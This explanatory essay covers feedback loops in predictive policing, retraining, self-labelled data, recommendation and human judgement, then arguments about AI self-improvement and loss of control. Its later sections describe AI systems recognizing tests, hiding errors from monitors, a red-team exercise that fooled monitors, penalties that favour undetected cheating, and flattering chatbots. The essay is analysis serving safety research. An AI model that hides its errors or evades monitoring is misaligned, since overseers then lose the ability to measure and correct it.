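Deployed predictive policing systems often forecast crimes that victims report. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three Los Angeles police divisions received daily maps marking 20 target areas, each 500 feet square. An algorithm selected the areas on randomly chosen days, and a human analyst selected them on the others. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference between algorithm days and analyst days in the ethnic make-up of the people arrested. Arrests inside the target areas roughly doubled on algorithm days, but those areas also had more crime. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower on algorithm days in the third, at 8.5% compared with 14.9%.

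This is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more biased than the analysts' choices did from one day to the next, but it does not test the loop that Lum and Isaac simulated. The algorithm used data on burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which patrols seldom discover for themselves. The algorithm's days and the analysts' days also occurred in the same divisions, so a slow drift in the records could have affected both. Brantingham and colleagues suggest that pessimism may be warranted if software learns from arrests or from offences that officers can choose whether to pursue.

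The software's benefits are also uncertain. According to R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing*, a favourable 2015 study of trials in Los Angeles and Kent had several authors with a financial stake in PredPol. A randomized trial by RAND in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime.

Patrols can also push the loop the other way by preventing crime. If they prevent more recorded crimes in an area than they discover, the area will get fewer patrols after the next forecast. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill, 2020) describes a 12-month experiment in Pittsburgh with 36 predicted hot spots at a time, covering half a per cent of the city. Extra patrols alternated weekly between the two halves of each police zone. Hot spots with the patrols had 25.3% fewer serious violent crimes than those without, and the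 researchers found no evidence of excessive arrests of minority residents.

Half of these hot spots were temporary flare-ups, which spread patrols across more of the city. The weekly alternation also meant no place received the extra patrols two weeks running. Both features would interrupt a runaway loop, so the experiment can't show what would happen without them. Fitzpatrick and colleagues stress that the results depended on community-oriented policing, and that aggressive policing could do substantial harm.

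### When repeated retraining settles

Predictive policing is one case in which a prediction can change what it predicts. Lending is another, because a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general condition under which such a loop settles when a developer repeatedly retrains a model on data that the previous model helped produce.

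The condition uses three numbers. The sensitivity ε is the most that the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. (The shift is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that data points would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.) The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the parameters or the data change. The curvature γ is the least amount by which that slope must steepen as the parameters move. If two different models go through one round of deployment and retraining, the distance between them changes by a factor of at most

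εβ/γ

The ratio εβ/γ is an upper limit on the loop gain. If it is below one, retraining approaches a single stable model from any starting point. With ε = 0.1, β = 4 and γ = 1, the ratio is 0.4, and the distance to the stable model falls below 1% of its initial value within six rounds. Low curvature is dangerous because many models then fit the data almost equally well, and a small shift in the data can move the best one far.

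Perdomo and colleagues also construct loops that never settle when one of the conditions fails. In one, the outcome is always 0 if the model predicts one half or more, and always 1 if it predicts less. Retraining then makes the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, repeats that convergence is not guaranteed if any of the assumptions fails. The loss of a neural network usually lacks the required curvature, so for most modern models the conditions show which factors matter but can't guarantee convergence.

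A feedback loop can settle and still change outcomes considerably. Suppose that an outcome has a 70% chance in half of all cases and a 30% chance in the rest, and that each prediction moves the real chance away from 50% by a quarter of the prediction's distance from 50%. In the first group, a prediction of 70% raises the chance to 75%. A retrained model then predicts 75%, which raises the chance to 76.25%, and with further retraining it settles at about 76.7%. This is the feedback recursion with a gain of 0.25. The final predictions match the real chances exactly, so checking their accuracy would not reveal that they had raised the chance by almost seven percentage points.

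The stable model is also not necessarily the best. In this example, predicting 90% gives the lowest squared error. That prediction is wrong, but it pushes the real chance to 80%, which makes outcomes easier to predict. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives cases in which the only stable model is the worst one available.

Data from earlier rounds can help a loop settle. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on such data converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest data alone. For example, with a loop gain of −1.2, each model overshoots and the swings grow by 20% per round. If the developer trains on an equal mixture of data from the last two models, the swings shrink by about 23% per round. The mixture helps less when an error reinforces itself. With a gain of +1.2,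 it only slows the error's growth from 20% to about 13% per round.

A developer can also raise γ by penalizing large parameter values. This lowers the limit on the gain but moves the model away from the best fit to its current data, so the developer gives up some performance for stability, a common trade-off in control. The developer has to learn how strongly people respond, ε, from observation. Perdomo and colleagues used real credit records in their simulation, but they had to assume how applicants would react to the model.

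### Models that label their own training data

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studies a loop in which a model supplies labels without changing the things it labels. Some people tag their photographs by hand, others accept a model's suggestions, and the next model trains on both. Each round adds m examples with human labels and k with model labels, and keeps all the old data.

How much a feedback loop amplifies bias depends on how the model handles uncertainty. Suppose a set of photographs shows women in hospitals, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A model that always chooses the most likely label will label them all nurses, which skews the next dataset further toward nurses. If the model instead samples its labels, choosing "nurse" two thirds of the time, it preserves the original proportions.

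Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if the bias of its models' labels stays within δ of the bias in their training data. They prove that total amplification then never exceeds

δ·(m + k)/m

however many rounds follow, provided that δ doesn't grow with the dataset. This is the formula b/(1 − g) again, with δ as the fresh error and the model's share of new labels as the gain. The limit is 2δ if the model supplies half of the new labels and 5δ if it supplies 80%.

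Three controlled experiments tested this. In the first, half of the images showed dogs, and the rest were divided among nine other classes. After 90 rounds, the share of images that the model labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.3 percentage points when the model supplied half of the new labels, and by 0.8 points when it supplied 80%. Accuracy also improved because the dataset had grown tenfold, so a developer watching accuracy alone would have missed the growing bias.

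The second experiment used photographs of activities in which about 70% of the people were labelled "female". The first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, this rose to 95% when the model supplied half of the new labels and 97% when it supplied 80% of them. Most of the increase over the original 70% therefore came before any feedback. For activities with mostly male labels, the predictions shifted towards "male".

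In a text experiment, Taori and Hashimoto had GPT-2 complete sentences and counted the quotation marks, which were common in its repetitive output. Over 13 rounds, the average count rose from 0.4 to 0.6 when the model sampled its words, and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search, which looks for the most probable text. The beam-search result exceeded the predicted limit, probably because the method isn't calibrated. Training the model for five times as long, so that it nearly memorized its data, lowered the final count to 0.8 but raised the model's perplexity on new text from 32 to 599.

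Sampling also lowers accuracy. In the hospital example, always saying "nurse" is right 67% of the time, while sampling is right only 56% of the time. So the rule that reaches the performance limit, the best accuracy the pictures allow, is the one that amplifies the bias. This supports the claim about performance limits, but only where the information leaves real uncertainty. If the pictures showed who was a doctor, the most accurate model would label everyone correctly and would not amplify the bias.

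### Recommendation

The same choice arises in recommendation systems. Pedreschi (2025) describes a potentially endless loop in which users' choices provide training data and the resulting recommendations shape later preferences. If a user chooses comedies 60% of the time and dramas 40%, a system that always recommends the type the user is more likely to choose offers only comedies, while one that recommends each type in proportion to the user's interest keeps the 60/40 split. Taori and Hashimoto cite earlier work in which optimizing strictly for accurate rankings crowded out minority groups, who then left the platform. They mention proportional recommendations as a possible remedy.

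A user's taste can stay broad while their recommendations narrow. A user who is offered only comedies will watch only comedies, so the records will show no interest in drama even if the user would still enjoy one. Suppose that a user's preference for comedy starts at 60%, and each round of comedies moves it a fraction h of the remaining way towards 100%. After 50 rounds the preference is still 60% if h is zero, but 76% if h is 0.01 and above 99% if h is 0.1. The result of a simulation therefore depends largely on the value it assumes for h. A platform could estimate h by giving randomly chosen users more varied recommendations for a while, then offering all users the same selection and comparing their choices.

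Chatbots also expose people to a much narrower range of knowledge than a basic web search, according to the University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026). B.T.'s *Ensidig brug af chatbots kan resultere i videnskollaps* (2026) reports that even the best of the 27 language models in the study gave nearly a fifth less variety than Google. The researchers warn of "knowledge collapse", but this would be a feedback loop only if the narrower answers also narrowed what people later write or what later models learn.

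### Experiments on human judgement

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments on how people learn from a biased AI system, with 1,401 participants in total. In the main experiment, 50 people each saw 100 groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average face was more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers classified the groups as "more sad" 65.3% of the time.

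Another 50 people first did the task alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged each group, saw the network's answer and could change their own. Their initial answers drifted towards the network's bias, from 50.7% "more sad" in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. The average was 56.3%, an effect size of 0.84, which is large by the usual convention.

In the human-only comparison, 50 people replaced the network. They saw the first group's answers and then judged new faces, answering "more sad" 54.8% of the time, which was not significantly different from the first group. Another 50 people then interacted with the answers of those who had replaced the network. Their own rate of "more sad" answers did not change significantly, moving from 50.6% to 51.5% (effect size 0.10). Part of the contrast with the network condition came from what people believed about their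 partner. Participants who believed that the network was a person answered "more sad" 55.3% of the time in the last block, and those who believed that human answers came from an AI did so 54.6% of the time.

Further tests showed that the network amplified bias because its training labels were noisy:

| Training labels | Labels correct | Bias in labels (points) | Bias in network (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
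| Correct | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Nearly correct, slight bias | 97% | 3 | 3 |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 | 15 |
| Random, slight bias | 50% | 3 | 50 |

The last row shows the same effect as the hospital example. If labels are random but 53% are "sad", the most accurate strategy is to say "sad" every time. The amplification depended on how much uncertainty the labels left, and a network that was 96% accurate showed almost no amplification.

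These figures suggest a loop gain of about two to four, the factor by which one trip round the loop multiplied the bias. The first group's bias was 3.1 points, and the network multiplied it by about five. People who worked with the network took on only part of its bias, 6.3 points on average and 11.4 in the last block, so the network supplied all of the amplification. The estimate is very uncertain because the first group's true bias could have been anywhere from about one to six points. Glickman and Sharot also did not train a second network on the later group's answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether another trip would multiply the bias again.

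In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots moved right. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their own bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points, an effect size of 0.28. Another 50 people used only this algorithm, for longer, and ended up with a bias of about 5 points. People took on roughly 8% to 20% of the algorithm's bias and underestimated its influence on them. An accurate algorithm improved their judgement by a similar amount, reducing the average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points.

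The third experiment was also controlled but used a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion, which produced white men 85% of the time when asked for pictures of a financial manager. One hundred people chose which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager, before and after briefly viewing such pictures. They chose white men 32.4% of the time before and 38.2% after, while a control group that saw abstract patterns went from 28.4% to 27.3%. The effect size for the difference between the groups was 0.46. How long any of these changes last is unknown.

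Later work extends the question to conversation. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarizes a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which found that flattering chatbots made people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts. The flattery also increased people's trust in the chatbots and their preference for them, and user ratings can carry that preference back into training. Dohnány and colleagues propose that chatbots and vulnerable users can reinforce each other's beliefs over long conversations, to the point of contributing to psychiatric illness. Their paper offers a framework for explaining such cases but does not measure how often the loop occurs or how strong it is.

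## The argument about AI that improves itself

An AI system that helps to develop its successor is part of a larger loop than a model that only supplies training text, because its mistakes can affect the successor's training methods, data and tests all at once. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company acknowledges that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, might increase the risk of people losing control. The argument that small errors would then compound has four steps:

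1. AI systems take over more and more of the work of developing AI.
2. Each round of development adds small errors in the new system's goals or judgement, and the next round inherits them.
3. Competition keeps each system at its performance limit, meaning the hardest work it can do, which leaves little capacity for finding and correcting errors.
4. Correction therefore falls behind, and the errors compound.

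The feedback recursion shows what the conclusion requires. Suppose that building a successor multiplies an inherited error by a, that checks remove a share c of the result, and that each round adds a new error b:

e(t+1) = a(1 − c)·e(t) + b

The error stays bounded only if c, the fraction of it that checks remove each round, is greater than 1 − 1/a, where a is the factor by which the error grows each round without correction. Checks must remove more than 17% of the error per round if a is 1.2, more than 50% if a is 2, and more than 90% if a is 10. If a is one or less, any steady correction is enough. The argument therefore depends on a as well as on whether competition weakens the checks. Nobody has measured a for the goals of an AI system.

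The premises about automation and about the effect of competition on safety work are both empirical. Developers have begun to measure automation, but there is less evidence about competition. There is some indirect evidence that models inherit errors, such as the habit of mentioning goblins that continued from one ChatGPT model to the next, but that habit was a verbal tic rather than a goal. The claim that errors will accumulate faster than they can be corrected rests mainly on analogies.

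### How much AI research AI already does

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents are speeding up the company's research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

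There is no sign in these figures that agents' hourly risk of failure rises on longer tasks. If that risk were constant, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, so 46% would fall to about 21%. The reported rate is well above that, at 35%. The March rate of 13% was also above the 5% that the same calculation gives. The test is rough because the longer tasks may be of a different kind and researchers choose which tasks to give the agents.

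AI systems are still far from being able to improve themselves without people. If a project needed ten of the shorter tasks in a row and nobody repaired the failures, agents would finish it about once in 2,400 attempts. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that people are still central to AI development. Success varied by type of work, from 25% for writing the code that runs finished models to 79% for monitoring training runs. Agents are therefore already fairly good at one kind of checking, though watching a run for technical faults is much easier than checking a model's goals.

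Anthropic's position is harder to judge. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. After the next report, METR had extensive access to non-public data, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests of models' ability to automate research had saturated, so they can't measure further progress.

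### From a warning about loops to a claim of impossibility

*Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* makes the mildest version of the argument, which concerns feedback in general. It argues that a system that cannot learn from its own results needs someone else to improve it, which gives a person the chance to intervene. It proposes limits on AI that changes its behaviour without a person in the loop, and guesses that these would make the world perhaps 20% safer. It also acknowledges that the boundary between open-loop and closed-loop systems is hard to draw, because two open-loop systems can form a closed loop together, and a model with fixed weights can still change its behaviour by using a memory.

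A commenter on that essay pointed out that factories have used neural networks in closed-loop control since the mid-1990s. Their engineers limit the direction, size and speed of each adjustment. A closed loop is therefore not dangerous in itself, although these controllers do not design their own replacements.

*Substrate Needs Convergence* makes the much stronger claim that AI able to maintain itself without people would come under evolutionary pressure to expand until Earth was uninhabitable for biological life. "Substrate" here means the physical material a system is made of. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* sets out the reasoning without taking a position on whether the theory is true. According to the theory, no system can foresee all the effects of changing itself. Some of these effects will make parts of the AI better at growing or copying themselves, selection will favour those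 parts, and no possible form of control could prevent this indefinitely. The theory also holds that machines would outcompete living things and need conditions that are deadly to them.

In this version of the argument, the competition is among the AI's own parts, so the argument doesn't depend on rival developers or on systems being at their performance limit. It would apply even to a single superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) that started with good goals.

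Supporters and critics in the comments agreed that the argument depends on the claim about control. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* omits the proof of that claim. When a commenter asked where to find the proof, a proponent did not provide it and replied that people first had to spend time understanding the premises.

The essay instead offers an analogy. The pressure of a gas is predictable because the motions of its molecules average out, whereas small errors in predicting the paths of three bodies that orbit one another grow exponentially. If the world is more like the three bodies, even a superintelligence can't predict the long-run effects of its actions. But this limits open-loop prediction, where nothing is measured along the way. A controller that measures the result at every step and corrects the error doesn't need to predict far ahead. If an error doubles each round and a correction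 then removes 60% of it, the remaining error shrinks by a fifth per round.

Control theory proves that some systems change too fast for their controllers to stabilize, such as a stick too short to balance. Each of these proofs relies on a known growth rate and a known limit on the controller. Proving that no control can ever be enough would require establishing both for every possible self-maintaining AI, and the analogy doesn't establish either of them.

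*Lenses of Control* replies that ordinary engineering controls the wrong kind of error. Engineers have become very good at preventing jet crashes but have put much less effort into managing jets' effects on society. The inventors of the plough likewise didn't plan the large populations, social hierarchies and wars that farming helped bring about, which in turn influenced later inventions. The essay adds that AI would have many components that learn different things in different places and affect one another, and that selection would exploit any gap in the controls.

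These examples show that a technology can change the world in ways its makers didn't foresee or control. But *Lenses of Control* itself says that engineers put little effort into controlling the wider effects of jets, so the jet example can't show that greater effort would fail.

The essay's argument is stronger if one failure can be permanent. If every round carries the same small risk of irreversible loss of control, the chance of avoiding it approaches zero as the rounds continue. But this does not follow if the risk falls quickly enough. If it starts at 1% and shrinks by a tenth each round, the total risk never exceeds 10%, however many rounds follow. The impossibility claim therefore needs a reason why better understanding could not reduce the risk fast enough. One commenter asked whether the predicted failure would happen on any timescale that matters. The writer replied that the theory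 does not rely on infinite time, but gave no rate.

Another commenter argued that an AI with good goals could also understand the theory and would shut itself down before becoming dangerous. A supporter objected that this assumes the AI's good goals last long enough for it to act on them, and that it has no other goal it would rather pursue.

### Working below the limit

A commenter on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* disputed the claim that small errors lead to loss of control. People run complicated systems with very low failure rates, the commenter argued, and a system that operates below its limits can use the spare capacity for backups and safeguards that cancel small errors before they build up. The commenter expected greater intelligence to make this easier.

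In the recursion, such spending raises c. With a = 1.2 and b = 0.01, modest differences in checking matter a great deal:

| Error removed per round | Loop gain | Error after 10 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.08 | 0.14 | no limit |
| 25% | 0.9 | 0.065 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

One reply cited the Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight, despite the company's procedures and earlier disasters that should have made everyone more careful. The incident shows that a control system can miss something important, but it doesn't show errors growing over time. A better objection was that backups work well in aviation because the software isn't constantly changing, whereas a backup of an AI system that keeps learning soon goes out of date. Developers can still keep old versions as a fixed standard for comparison, but an old version may not be able to evaluate work beyond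 its own ability.

The premise about competition concerns whether developers will maintain this spare capacity. Suppose a round of development takes ten weeks and thorough checks add two. Every 60 weeks, a developer that does the checks falls one round behind a rival that skips them. If most customers go to whichever developer is slightly ahead, this delay is expensive.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. The call for rules suggests that he doubts voluntary restraint would be enough. But competition doesn't always remove safety margins. Competing manufacturers still limit their automatic controllers, probably because they pay for the damage when a process runs out of control. The pressure on AI developers to cut safety margins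 should therefore depend on how much of the harm from a failure they bear. Rules that apply to every developer would also reduce the competitive disadvantage of taking the extra two weeks.

### Feedback control as a reply

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2025 that compounding error is a property of open-loop plans, which are carried out without feedback. He compared the usual picture of AI self-improvement to sending a rocket to Mars by aiming it perfectly at launch and never steering it. Over 200 million kilometres, an aiming error of a hundredth of a degree would make the rocket miss by about 35,000 kilometres, or five times the planet's diameter. Space agencies solve this by measuring the rocket's course and correcting it on the way, rather than by making launches ever more precise.

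Millidge thinks that the same approach could keep a developing AI system near good values. Feedback would make the starting point less important, so the first system's values would only have to be roughly right. Feedback would also work without an exact theory of self-improvement. A controller can be far simpler than the thing it controls, as a thermostat is, which offers some hope that people and weaker AI systems could supervise stronger ones. He proposes starting with a system that accepts correction, then pausing after each round of development to test it in many different ways and correct it.

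This is a good answer to the claim that small errors must compound, but it is too strong as a general rule because feedback can itself make errors grow, as it does in the shower. Millidge also suggests that standard linear quadratic regulators could work near the target. But developers mostly have to estimate a model's goals from its behaviour, and these regulators lose their guarantees when they rely on estimates, as in Doyle's example.

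A reader also objected that many people who fear advanced AI don't expect errors to grow from one round to the next. They expect an early system to already have the wrong goals but be too weak to act on them. It would accept correction until it became capable enough to resist. The error could then stay the same size while its consequences changed suddenly, and a controller that waited for harmful behaviour would react too late.

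### The requirements of the reply

Millidge says feedback control needs a target, sensors, ways of correcting the system, and short delays. His reply holds only to the extent that developers can supply these.

The target is the least developed part. A rocket's distance from its planned course can be measured, but there is no agreed measure of how far a model is from good values. Developers can measure narrower proxies, such as how often a model breaks a rule. Feedback can hold a measurement at its target without correcting an error in the measurement. For example, a thermostat that reads two degrees low keeps a room two degrees too warm, however quickly it responds.

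The best outside evidence on how well Anthropic's methods detect misalignment is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low as of July. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to safeguards or training. They considered the company's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report, so it isn't a direct test of those methods.

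Their agreement rests on the models' limited ability, which self-improvement would change. A low reading also gives little reassurance if it might have been low anyway. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists related limitations, including that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes and that important traits might change suddenly as models grow.

Developers can correct a model by retraining it, altering its internal activity or going back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did within about a day when GPT-4o became sycophantic. Millidge's minimum requirement is that a correction moves the system in the intended direction. Retraining doesn't always meet it, since penalizing the cheating that a monitor detects can favour the cheating it misses. Corrections must also cover every way a system can go wrong, because an uncorrected error can keep growing however well developers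 control the others.

The effect of a delay depends on its length relative to a round. Three months of testing is half a round if a new model takes six months to build, but three rounds if it takes one month. By shortening rounds, automation could therefore weaken a control system that had worked well, even if testing became no slower. Millidge proposes pausing development until the tests are finished. This works technically, but it requires developers to accept a delay that, under the competition premise, they will avoid. Some faults also escape notice for a long time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* mentions a gap in the company's classifiers, the automatic filters that help guard against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, which went unnoticed for eleven months.

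### When the system can affect its own measurements

Unlike a rocket, an AI system might act differently because someone is measuring it. It could recognize a test and behave better than usual, or help write the software that monitors it. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognize tests more often than it thinks. Its *Risk Report* also includes a review, written by the company's own model, Claude, of the risk assessment. Such a review may find real mistakes, but it isn't independent evidence about Claude.

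METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a test of monitoring in which a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI agent. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that also covered the notes and brainstorming behind the attempt would have caught the researcher almost at once. METR therefore judged that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors. This protection depends on models continuing to do their planning where monitors can read it.

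The effect of a distorted measurement can be surprisingly hard to see. Suppose that an uncorrected error grows by 20% per round, that each round adds 0.01, and that developers remove an amount equal to 80% of the error they measure. If the system hides a share h of its error, the loop gain is 1.2 − 0.8(1 − h):

| Share of error hidden | Loop gain | True error after 10 rounds | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
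| 0 | 0.4 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.045 | 0.022 |
| 75% | 1.0 | 0.100 | 0.025 |
| 90% | 1.12 | 0.175 | 0.018 |

After ten rounds, the loop that hides 90% of its error looks almost the same as the one that hides none, although its true error is ten times larger and still growing. In this example, the control fails once the system hides more than three quarters of its error.

Errors can stay hidden without any plan to deceive. If developers keep correcting the errors they can see, those they can't see make up a growing share of what remains. Reward-seeking could have a similar effect. A commenter on *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* described an even simpler case, in which an AI system checks all new training text against claims it has already accepted. If one of those claims is false, the system rejects the text that would correct it, so the next model is never trained on that text.

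The remedy is to keep some measurements outside the loop. Developers can hold back tests that never influence training, ask outside evaluators to run them, and plant known faults to see how many the monitors detect. If the monitors catch only 20 of 100 planted faults, they may be missing most of the real ones too. Planted faults are an imperfect guide, because the faults people think to plant may be easier to find than those that arise in training.

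Small models could provide a first estimate of how errors grow in such a loop. Researchers could give a model a known fault, let each generation prepare the training data and tests for the next, and track the fault with a separate test that no model can influence. Running the loop without correction would measure a. Adding different amounts of independent checking would show how much is needed to stop the growth, and letting the models help with the checks would show how much that amount changes. Comparing models working at their limit with models given easier work and more checking would test the premise about competition. These measurements would replace some of the analogies, though they might not carry over to frontier systems.
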